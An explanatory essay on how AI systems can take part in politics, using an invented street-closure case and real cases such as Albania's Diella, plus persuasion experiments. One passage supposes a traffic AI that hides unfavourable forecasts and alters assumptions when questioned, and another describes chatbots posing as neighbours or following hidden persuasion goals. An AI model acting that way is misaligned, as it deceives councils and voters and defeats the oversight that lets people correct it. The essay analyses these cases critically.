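# How a general-purpose AI could take part in politics and collective decisions

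## What it means for an AI to take part in politics

Politics is how a group makes decisions that bind all its members, such as who holds office, what the law forbids and how to spend common money. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) divide government into politics and administration, which overlap in practice. Politics, in their narrower sense, concerns who decides, who makes the rules and how a society selects those people. Administration concerns the institutions and daily choices through which a government acts. An AI can take part in either, for example by answering a voter's question about a candidate or sorting claims in a benefits office.

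Politics is conducted largely through language. Candidates give speeches, interest groups write to legislators, legislators draft bills, and citizens argue at public meetings. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues infer from this that conversational machines could have far-reaching effects on democracy. Unlike a ballot scanner, which is used at one step of an election, software that can hold a conversation can be used at almost every step.

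The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding, translating or generating images. In practice, such a system is now built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software. For example, a chatbot asked about a planning dispute explains the rules for objecting, while an agent can find the right form, draft the objection, file it, check for a reply and book a slot at the hearing.

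Current AI systems can write, translate and program. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as weaker at work that calls for judgement. OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

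### Four stages of a collective decision

A collective decision has four stages: people set the agenda, form opinions, combine those opinions by a vote or a bargain, and carry out the result. An invented example shows where an AI can enter each stage. The nine-member council of a city of 60,000 people must decide whether to close Mill Street, a shopping street, to cars.

Someone first has to ask the question, and its wording affects which answers people consider. "Should we close Mill Street?" calls for a yes or no, while "How do we make Mill Street safer?" allows for answers such as speed bumps or a new crossing. An AI that sorts residents' complaints may be the reason Mill Street comes up at all, and an AI that drafts the motion helps determine which options the council considers.

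Residents and councillors then make up their minds by reading leaflets, talking to neighbours and, increasingly, asking a chatbot. Summerfield and colleagues use the term "epistemic impacts" for AI's effects on people's ability to make informed choices. They distinguish these from material impacts, which affect how elections and government work, and from foundational impacts, which affect the underlying principles, such as accountability and equality.

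The third stage turns many opinions into one result. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with a chapter on uses for AI at every step from preference to outcome. AI can draw out preferences that people have stated only in part, help voters pass their vote to somebody they trust, and help design the voting rule. By recommending a voting rule, an AI can change the outcome without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that four councillors want Mill Street open, three want it closed only at weekends, and two want it closed for good, and that the weekend plan is the second choice of the other six. If each councillor names one favourite, the open street wins with four votes. If the council compares the options in pairs, the weekend plan wins, beating the open street by five to four and full closure by seven to two.

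Whoever carries out the result must still decide which delivery vans may enter, when the barriers rise, whom to fine and whose appeal to allow. Officials have traditionally used their discretion in these decisions, and Bullock and colleagues treat the automation of that discretion as one of the main ways advanced AI could change government. This stage also affects the first one, because a badly run closure produces the complaints that start the next debate.

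### Influence and authority

Political influence means changing what others believe, want or decide, without the right to decide for them. Political authority is the recognised right to make decisions that bind others, for example by voting or holding office. A lobbyist may have a great deal of influence without any authority, and a newly elected councillor may have very little influence despite having authority from the first day.

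A rough way to tell advice from a formal role in a decision is to ask what happens if everyone ignores the AI's output. A council can ignore an AI's advice on Mill Street without doing anything wrong, but if it has given the AI a vote and then doesn't count it, it has broken its own rules.

An AI with no formal authority can still largely determine a decision through its influence. If a councillor always votes as her AI assistant recommends, anyone who wanted to predict her votes would study the assistant. She still holds the seat, though, and voters can question her and remove her. Her formal position matters because it determines who must answer for the decision and who can reverse it.

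### Six roles, and whose aims they serve

The aims behind an AI's behaviour could be those of its user, its operator, its developer or the AI itself. The user is the person who gives it instructions or talks to it. The operator is the organisation that deploys it, such as a council, a party or a news site. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The aims are the AI's own if it steers towards something that none of the other three chose.

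An AI used as a tool does work that somebody else has specified, and that person decides what to do with the result. The clerk in the Mill Street case has 3,000 written responses from residents and asks a language model to group them by subject. The clerk sets the aims on the council's behalf, but the grouping can still bias the debate without anyone intending it. If the model files responses like "my mother cannot walk from the car park" under parking and not under disability, the councillors will read a summary in which access for disabled people looks like a minor worry.

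An adviser goes further and recommends a course of action. One councillor tells an assistant that she cares most about children's safety and the income of the shops, and asks how she should vote. The assistant ought to serve her aims, but the operator may have instructed it to stay neutral on local disputes, and the developer's training has shaped what it treats as a balanced answer. She also has little means of checking its advice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a widely used measure of what agents can do, relies mainly on self-contained software tasks that a program can score against clear criteria. No program can score whether closing Mill Street was right, so a good record on such tasks gives her only limited reason to trust the advice.

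A persuader talks to one person on behalf of another. The shopkeepers' association sets up a chatbot that messages residents and argues for keeping the street open. Residents type the questions, but the chatbot works for the association, which is its operator. The chatbot persuades fairly if it truthfully points out that the plan removes two loading bays. If it poses as a worried neighbour, it is manipulating residents, which means influencing them by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. An adviser can also become a persuader without the user's knowledge, for example when an operator takes the association's money to bias an assistant that residents believe is working for them.

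A delegate states views, negotiates or votes on behalf of a particular person or group, and should pursue their aims. For example, a bus driver who works evenings and cannot attend the hearings might send an AI agent to support the street closure as long as his route keeps its stop. If somebody at the hearing proposes closing the street at weekends and moving the stop by 200 metres, the driver's instructions don't settle how to respond, so the agent must either ask him or guess. Each guess gives a little more influence over the decision to whoever shaped how the agent guesses.

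An office-holder has authority of its own. The council might give an AI system administrative authority by letting it decide each day when the Mill Street barriers go up, within limits the council sets. It might also give an AI political authority, a far larger step, by adding a tenth seat with a vote on the closure. The world's few experiments with AI ministers and candidates have approached that step in different ways. An AI in office formally serves the public, but its conduct depends on the people who write its instructions, choose the model and decide when to replace it, and residents may not know who those people are.

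The sixth role is that of a party with aims of its own. An AI in this role steers persistently towards an outcome that its user, operator and developer did not choose and would not endorse, and it finds another route when blocked. This does not imply that the AI is conscious. Suppose the city's traffic system learned in training to keep average delays low, and closing Mill Street would raise them. When the council asks for forecasts, the system supplies only those that make the closure look bad. When an engineer asks for the missing figures, it changes the assumptions behind them. An ordinary error would not adapt in this way. But the same behaviour could result from a developer or operator secretly building in a preference for open roads, and telling the two apart would require access to the system's training and instructions as well as its answers.

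The roles are not listed in order of danger. A persuader that reaches every household in the city could matter more than an office-holder that operates a barrier. One AI can also fill several roles at once, and an AI with aims of its own would most likely appear to be a tool or an adviser, since people already give AI those roles.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that the word "tool" has already misled lawmakers. They think certain advanced systems now act as centres of power, and that governments should treat them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. As evidence, they cite AI systems that screen job applicants, decide loan applications and direct flows of information with very little human involvement. Their claim is about how these systems function, and it leaves open whether an AI is a person or has moral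 status. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Authoritative power comes closest to political authority, while epistemic and narrative power come closest to influence.

The argument shows that an AI can matter politically without holding any office. It is less persuasive as a reason to put all such systems into one category, because whose aims an AI serves is a separate question from how much power it has. A bank's loan software has power over applicants, but it serves the bank, and a legislature that dislikes the results can regulate the bank. The shopkeepers' chatbot and the self-serving traffic system might both count as actors because of their effects, but they need different remedies. The first calls for a rule that binds the association, while the second calls for engineers who can find the fault and a council able to switch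 the system off.

### Politics as a complex system

Knowing an AI's role and its effect on one person is not enough to determine its effect on the outcome. Politics is a complex social system in which many people influence one another, so the overall result can differ sharply from what studying each person separately would suggest.

A common illustration is a standing ovation in a hall of 100 people. The first person will stand whatever happens, the second will stand once one person is up, the third once two are up, and so on, so everyone ends up standing. If the second person were slightly more reserved and also waited for two, only the first person would stand, even though the two audiences liked the play almost equally well.

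The cause is a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. In the first hall, the feedback amplifies the change, because each person who stands prompts another to stand. Feedback can also damp a change, as when people sit down again because the applause has gone on too long. Where amplifying feedback is strong, a system may have a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further change moves the whole population to a different state. Mathematical models of opinion make these ideas precise.

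Mill Street has both kinds of loop. Each protest poster in a shop window makes the next shopkeeper more willing to put one up, which amplifies the campaign. Once the shopkeepers seem to be winning, parents who had taken the closure for granted start writing to the council, which dampens the campaign. An AI can act on either loop. An AI that persuades one well-placed shopkeeper may supply the missing second person in the hall. An assistant that tells residents how many of their neighbours support each side may stop a false impression from spreading.

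The same AI can therefore be decisive in one setting and irrelevant in another. If the council is split four to four and the ninth member votes the way her messages urge, a few hundred messages may decide the outcome, but they would not change a seven-to-two vote. People who deploy an AI cannot easily exploit this sensitivity. Pournaras and colleagues point out that systems with randomness, delays and network effects are often difficult for machine learning to model, predict and control. A campaign that hopes to change a city's decision with a small intervention will usually not know where to intervene, and it may provoke a reaction that defeats it.

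Complex systems also depend on their history. Suppose that the council closes Mill Street for a six-month trial. Cafés put tables on the roadway, the bus company redraws its routes and drivers find other ways to work. By the end, a majority may want to keep the closure, even though a majority would have rejected it at the start. Without the trial, the same residents might have stayed content with the traffic. Bullock and colleagues apply this reasoning to free societies, whose institutions they regard as a path-dependent balance that is not guaranteed to last. It also applies to giving an AI a role. If the council has an AI read residents' letters and lets go of the staff who used to read them, a later council that wants human readers back will have to find the money, hire new people and train them when no one on the staff remembers how to do the job.

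## Holding office and having a vote

Political standing means holding political authority in one's own right, as a voter, a legislator or a minister does. Calling an AI a "minister" or "candidate" doesn't by itself give it standing. That depends on the rules governing the role, and above all on whether the AI's decisions take effect without a human adopting them.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI the title of an office. Diella started as a chatbot in January 2025. The National Agency for the Information Society, which runs the government's digital systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member that would oversee all state contracts for goods and services. Tirana Times'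 *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

Two presidential decrees formalized the appointment, each through a provision on the virtual minister. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed the prime minister, and decree 333 of 15 September appointed the Council of Ministers. Opposition deputies objected that these provisions created a new ministerial structure and gave Rama a responsibility that neither the Constitution nor any statute provides for.

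Diella's work was more modest than the announcement suggested. *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report, describes a system that helped people apply for government services online and was expected to start comparing bids for contracts soon. In August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations had already credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, although Diella had not yet assessed a bid.

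Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. In December 2025 they placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* (the agency's Albanian initials) reported that eight people were accused of manipulating its tenders. The prosecutors allege that officials steered contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. The authorities ordered over €40 million in assets seized. As of August 2026 the prosecutors had indicted nobody. IntelliNews notes that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

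The case exposes a weakness in Rama's argument for Diella, but it doesn't show that Diella was corrupt or that anyone tampered with it. Although software cannot take a bribe, the people who maintain it can, and they could change how it scores a bid or which documents it receives. An AI minister moves the opportunity for corruption from the official who awards the contract to the people who control the system.

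### The court's decision

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the two provisions. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the ruling, which examines three powers the court might have used and finds that none of them fits:

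- The court can review general rules made by public bodies. It held that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister as an individual and laid down no general rule.
- It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers. The deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.
- It can examine whether the holder of a constitutional office was eligible for it. Whatever the decrees called Diella, the court found no such office-holder.

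The decrees therefore stayed in force, and the court never ruled on whether they were constitutional. In what it called its first case on AI, it did state the general principle that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change the constitutional order of responsibility.

The court's full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court called Diella an AI program that had no legal capacity and could not act independently, and so had no rights of its own. The court described it as a tool for processing data in procurement. It also said Diella was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility for its acts. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down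 as unconstitutional.

Diella therefore has a title but no legal authority. If officials ignored its assessment of a bid, they would not be overriding a minister. But the court also said that the rules on eligibility and incompatible functions don't apply to Diella, because it is not a person. Those rules exist to keep people with conflicting interests out of office. If officials came to adopt every recommendation the system made, its builders would have much of a procurement minister's influence without facing the same checks. To close that gap, accountability rules would need to cover the people behind the software.

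### A candidate with humans behind it

On 8 March 2026 Colombian voters could choose an option marked "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The option represented Gaitana IA, a blue avatar named after a legendary Indigenous woman, which campaigned for seats reserved for Indigenous communities. MITSMR Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* explains that Colombian electoral law does not let non-humans register, so two people were the legal candidates. Carlos Redondo Rincón, an engineer from the Zenú community who developed the system, ran for the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist, for the House of Representatives.

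The team planned to have Gaitana reduce a 200-page bill to a few simple pictures with the key facts and send them to community members, who would answer yes or no. Accounts differ on how the answers would decide the vote in parliament. MITSMR Middle East reported that whichever side passed 50% would determine it, while the project's co-founder, Natalia Aase, told Acosta (*‘Gaitana IA’*, 2026) that at least 100 people had to approve a decision. These rules can give opposite results. A bill with 80 yes answers out of 150 has a majority but too few approvals, while a bill with 120 out of 1,000 has enough approvals but no majority. The team could have required both, but a representative who promises to follow a rule needs to specify it beforehand.

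Aase said that humans led the project and that the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws" once participants had reached a consensus. She also said that Gaitana was not a generative AI like ChatGPT and only organised what users supplied. That makes it a consultation platform with an avatar, closer to a delegate that carries other people's views than to a politician with its own. If Redondo had won and then voted against the platform's result, his vote would have counted, because he would have held the seat.

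Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the vote for the Indigenous seat. Before the election, its developers had said that its policies drew on more than 10,000 online users. Getting people to take part on a website is evidently much easier than winning their votes, and some of those users may not have been eligible to vote. Aase argued that the design resists manipulation because nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. But anonymity also makes it harder to know that a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people, and one person with a hundred accounts would meet the threshold alone.

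### Seats on a board and in a cabinet

Two other governments have given AI systems formal roles on different terms. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's major state companies, announced that an AI called SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, without a vote, from January 2026.

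SKAI comes closer to holding authority, because it votes on a board whose decisions bind a company that manages a large part of Kazakhstan's wealth. Its vote could break a tie among the human directors, but it gives SKAI no say over the country's laws. The vote is real only if, under company law, leaving it out of the count would make a resolution invalid. If the human directors could pass the same resolution without it, SKAI would only be giving advice in the form of a vote. The state, which owns the fund, could also remove SKAI or change the model behind it.

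None of the four systems, then, has public authority that it can use against the wishes of the people who installed it.

### Who belongs to the electorate

These governments and candidates gave AI a role because they thought it would be useful. A different argument holds that a democracy might one day owe an AI a vote for the AI's own sake. It goes like this:

1. A democracy owes a vote to anyone who has interests at stake in its decisions, can take part in making them and is subject to them.
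2. What a being is made of, and how it came into existence, make no difference in themselves.
3. Some AI could meet all the conditions in the first premise.
4. A democracy would therefore owe that AI a vote.

Many people would reject the second premise because they think democracy is for humans. Some federations and associations give votes to member states, towns or companies, but these members act through human representatives, so they are weak evidence that a machine could vote in its own right. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) offers a more direct defence. It proposes that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on chips. Equal moral status need not bring equal political rights, though, since a ten-year-old matters as much as an adult but cannot vote.

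**Interests.** Some political theorists hold that everyone whose interests are affected by a decision should have a say in it. On this view, a baker in the next town who supplies the cafés on Mill Street has some claim to be heard, because she would lose orders if the council's decision drove them out of business. Whether a decision can affect an AI's interests depends on what counts as an interest. On a broad definition, anything organised around a goal has an interest in reaching it. A route-planning program would then have an interest in open roads, but a virus would also have an interest in spreading, so this definition is too broad to decide who should have a vote.

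The usual remedy is to count only the interests of beings that can have experiences, such as pleasure and pain. On that view, any present AI's claim depends on whether it can have experiences, which nobody can settle. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree, and that experts disagree about the criteria. A stricter alternative counts only the interest in forming and pursuing a plan for one's own life. An AI might meet that test without feeling anything. But the test would also give no political weight to the interests of infants and of some people with severe intellectual disabilities, which is a strong reason to reject it.

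**Agency.** Voters must be able to form a political judgement and act on it. This is why a democracy can care about infants and animals without giving them the vote. Current language models can compare party programmes and defend a choice, so they at least behave as if they can form a political judgement. The harder objection is that the choice may be someone else's. If a developer can train an AI to favour low business taxes, giving the AI a vote seems to give the developer a second one.

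A developer has far more control over an AI voter than parents and schools have over a human one. Defenders can fairly reply that upbringing shapes human voters too, and that nobody is disqualified for inheriting a party. But children often reject what their parents taught them, whereas a developer can test thousands of versions of an AI, keep the one that votes as intended and retrain it if it starts to vote differently. An AI voter would need some protection against its developer before its vote could count as its own. No current commercial system has that protection, and granting it would mean giving up some of the control that keeps these systems safe.

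**Subjection.** Other theorists think that anyone bound by the law should have a vote. This would favour a visitor who drives down Mill Street and must obey its barriers, even if the closure hardly affects her life, over the baker in the next town, who loses money but doesn't have to obey anything. On the most formal reading, the law binds whatever it recognises as a legal person. The argument is then circular for AI, because the existing electorate, through its legislature, would decide whether AI belongs to the electorate by deciding whether to make it a legal person.

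A more demanding reading requires the ability to follow the law, and the most demanding requires the ability to accept it as legitimate. Two drivers might stop at a red light on an empty road, one because of a camera and the other because she believes she ought to obey traffic law even when nobody is watching. Only the second treats the law as having authority. An AI trained to obey would also stop, and an observer could not tell from that alone whether it recognised any authority.

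Being subject to the law also normally means facing penalties. Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal sanctions depend on the threat of personal punishment to deter people, and that this threat may fail against minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. A copy of an AI that expects other copies to keep running has little reason to fear deletion. The law might have to punish the group or its creator instead, and it would then be hard to say which of them was being treated as the citizen.

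The argument is valid, but its third premise remains unproven for every existing system. Interests are the hardest condition to establish, because better performance on tasks is little evidence of whether a system experiences anything. An AI could also meet one condition and fail another. For example, a machine that suffers but cannot reason about politics would, like an animal, deserve protection but not a vote.

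### The copying problem

Suppose a future AI meets every condition and the law gives it one vote. In a referendum on whether to close Mill Street to cars, 22,000 human voters want to keep it open and 18,000 want to close it. The AI votes for closure, so the street stays open by 22,000 to 18,001. But if the AI makes 4,000 copies of itself before the deadline, and each copy registers and votes the same way, closure wins by 22,001 to 22,000 without any human changing their mind.

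In general, *d* + 1 new voters can overturn a lead of *d* votes if they all vote for the losing side. If each copy costs *c* to create and run, overturning the result costs *c*(*d* + 1), or €20,005 in this example at an invented cost of €5 a copy. If the number of copies doubled every day, one voter would become 4,096 in 12 days, enough to overturn the referendum. After 16 days there would be 65,536, enough to outvote all 40,000 humans even if the humans were unanimous. Humans cannot add voters this quickly, because a child takes about 18 years to reach voting age.

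Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem with "voting-clones", and imagine contests decided by who is willing and able to pay for the most copies. If the shopkeepers and the parents' group each have an AI voter and spend all their money on copies, the richer campaign wins the referendum. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

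One modification would make creators share their voting power with their copies. The AI and its 4,000 copies would each hold 1/4,001 of a vote, and the street would stay open by 22,000 to 18,001 however many copies existed. This treats the copies as one voter, but after ten years in different jobs, with different friends and memories, they may disagree about everything, and each could fairly complain of having almost no vote. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much an AI must differ from its original to count as new, since a campaign could otherwise alter each copy slightly and call it a separate person.

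Sharing one vote among copies also creates a new form of attack. Someone who dislikes an AI's politics could steal its files and make 99 unauthorised copies, cutting the original's vote to a hundredth. A rule could leave copies made without consent out of the split, but those copies would then have either no vote or a full vote each. If they had full votes, campaigns would claim that their own copies were stolen in order to gain votes.

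Another remedy limits how fast new minds can appear. If the city admitted only 100 new digital voters a year, the closure campaign would need 41 years to register 4,001. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, as well as a bond that a creator would have to post to cover the needs of its offspring. Critics can object that such rules violate reproductive freedom, but the two philosophers reply that societies would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. The rules would also be hard to enforce because a copy can exist on any suitable computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to be able to monitor privately owned machines, and they suggest an AI inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. A public that distrusts the inspector's operator might find this monitoring unacceptable,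 even for the sake of counting votes fairly.

Another proposal is to limit the political power of illegally made copies of an AI. This would deter campaigns from making them, but it would penalise the copies for something their creators did. Most legal systems long ago stopped giving children born outside marriage lesser inheritance rights, for much the same reason.

Finally, humans could keep a special privilege. The city could, for example, reserve 60% of the voting weight for humans and give digital voters 40%, however many there are. The human split of 22,000 to 18,000 would then contribute 33 points to the open street and 27 to closure. Digital voters could still reverse the result if more than 57.5% of them favoured closure, and anyone who could create enough copies to dominate the digital vote would control all 40 points. A reserved share keeps digital voters from overriding humans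 through numbers alone, but unless humans hold 100% of the weight, the city would also need one of the other remedies to protect digital voters from one another.

Shulman and Bostrom think that privileging humans over digital minds needs a better defence than loyalty to one's own kind, since people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans. One possible defence is that communities may favour those who share their social life, but an AI that has worked for years in a town's offices might belong to that life more than a stranger abroad does. Another option is to design digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. This would make the arrangement stable, but it is unclear whether engineered consent is worth anything.

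Even if an AI deserves a vote, that is not enough reason to give it one, because AIs can be copied and equal votes protect people only where nobody can manufacture voters. A legislature would need a workable definition of a single AI voter before it admitted the first one.

### Legal personhood and human responsibility

For now the law mostly rules out AI holding office or voting. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued. Idaho adopted a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, and a 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to recognise it in AI, animals, bodies of water and the weather. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one.

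Laws about AI personhood determine legal consequences and do not settle whether a machine has a mind. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, and no one supposes that the river thinks. Personhood alone would not give an AI a vote, since companies are legal persons and cannot vote in parliamentary elections. It matters for politics because it affects who pays and who is held responsible when something goes wrong.

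Pope Leo XIV made that concern central when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. As Catholic World News reported that month in "Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development", he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. If Diella were a legal person, for example, a company that unfairly lost a contract might have to sue an AI minister with no money, while the officials who ran the system denied having made the decision.

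A defender of AI personhood could answer that the law already handles artificial persons by requiring companies to keep accounts, name directors and sometimes carry insurance. That answer works only if humans remain liable for what the AI does, which is close to what the Pope asked for. His warning is more persuasive against personhood for today's tools than against every right an AI might be given. A legislature could forbid cruelty to a conscious AI, if one existed, and still hold its owner liable for everything the AI did.

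### Would voters accept it?

Public opinion seems more open to AI politicians than the law is, at least when the question is abstract. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021) asked people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national legislators and giving the seats to an AI with access to their data. The idea was supported by 51% of Europeans. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents opposed it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had never had a long conversation with an AI, and their answers may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI.

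The survey figure and Gaitana's result of under 2% measure different things, so one can't be used to correct the other. The survey asked people about an imaginary replacement for politicians in general. Colombian voters faced a little-known project that competed against human candidates for a reserved seat, and a vote for it would still have put a human in parliament. To learn how many people would give an AI a seat, a pollster would have to describe a specific system, say who controls it and tell respondents how they could remove it.

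## Persuading voters and manipulating them

An AI without an office or a vote can still affect an election by talking to voters. Whether it persuades them fairly is a separate question from how effectively it does so. Hidden persuasion is easier to condemn than open argument, but researchers found in 2026 that a single open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

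### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion becomes manipulation when it deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Deceiving someone means deliberately leading them to believe something false, so an assistant that gives the wrong polling date because its data are old has made a mistake but hasn't deceived anyone. Manipulation doesn't require deception, though. Suppose a companion chatbot talks to a lonely man every night and turns cold whenever he supports closing Mill Street. It tells him nothing false, but it manipulates him by exploiting his fear of losing company, which has nothing to do with the street.

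The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can check its intentions. It is easier to ask whether someone instructed the model to create a false belief or rewarded it for doing so in training. If a campaign learns that its chatbot persuades people with invented statistics and keeps using it, the campaign is deceiving voters, even though no human wrote the false statements.

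A rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would last if the person found out how it worked. The test gives the right answer in most cases, but it can fail. For example, a loyal voter may reject a fair argument after learning that a rival party made it.

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot what closing Mill Street to cars would change. It answers that the street would lose two loading bays and that the bus stop would move 200 metres. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out that children could cross to school more safely. If the shopkeepers' association has put its name on the chatbot, this is fair persuasion. The resident knows she is hearing one side, as she would from a lawyer in court, and can look for the other. If she believes the chatbot is neutral, the same answer misleads her, because she will assume it is complete.

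A hidden instruction to favour a policy goes further. For the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave an assistant such an instruction under the heading "Private confidential goals". They instructed it to nudge users for or against a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, by adding a sentence or two whenever the conversation touched on subjects like jobs or taxes. Although each argument might be sound and users could reject it, they could not discount it as people normally discount what an advocate tells them, because they didn't know the assistant was one. A developer could reply that every commercial assistant follows instructions its users never see. But most of those instructions, such as to keep answers short, would not bother a user who read them, while an instruction to argue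 against her own opinion probably would.

The clearest case is the association's chatbot posing as a worried neighbour. Suppose it signs its messages "Anna from number 14" and says she has lived on Mill Street for 20 years. Residents give a neighbour's opinion extra weight because she knows the street and has to live with the result, so the chatbot gains influence by lying about who it is. If it posed as several hundred such neighbours, it would also deceive the council about what the city thinks.

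Fact-checking alone cannot detect the manipulation in any of these cases, because every statement about the street could be true. An investigator would also need to know who controls the chatbot and what residents believed about it.

### Experiments in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on open persuasion during three national election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They exchanged three rounds of messages with it and rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after.

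After the conversation, the two American groups were 2.9 points apart. The gap was much larger in 2025 in Canada (10.0 points), where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland (9.9 points), where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. These gaps combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so each chatbot alone moved people less. In Canada, for example, the share of people who said they would vote for Carney differed by 8.4 percentage points between the two groups, but rose by 5.0 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot.

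The American effect was probably smaller because voters already had firm opinions about the candidates. One referee, in the journal's peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, found it noteworthy that Trump's ratings moved at all. Lin's team also ran an experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the result supports this explanation. Among the 193 of 500 participants without a strong view, chatbots arguing for and against the measure produced a gap of 22.7 points. The sample is small, but even the low end of the margin of error, 17 points, far exceeds the effect in the presidential race.

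*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. That would reduce the 2.9-point gap to about one point. Vargiu and Nai still put AI persuasion on a different scale from political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Part of that contrast comes from the setting. People can ignore an advert during a campaign, but participants in a paid survey have to read what the chatbot writes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared the two more fairly by testing both in the same survey. They randomly assigned people to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or do neither. Across three partisan issues, the chatbot persuaded people no better than the video.

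The chatbots depended heavily on evidence. When Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

### Why factual claims persuade and accuracy falls

A much larger experiment, also published in December 2025, examined what makes an AI persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

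Two widely feared techniques made little difference. Giving the model personal information about the user added 0.4 points to its effect, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points. The instructions mattered more, since a model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than those told only to be persuasive.

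The researchers counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion, so a conversation with 20 claims would be about 3 points more persuasive than one with 10. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims. An instruction to supply evidence might also make a model sound more confident.

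The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% passing the check, but accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. A likely reason is that each side of an issue has only so many well-documented facts, so a model making 25 claims may run out of them and add claims that only sound right.

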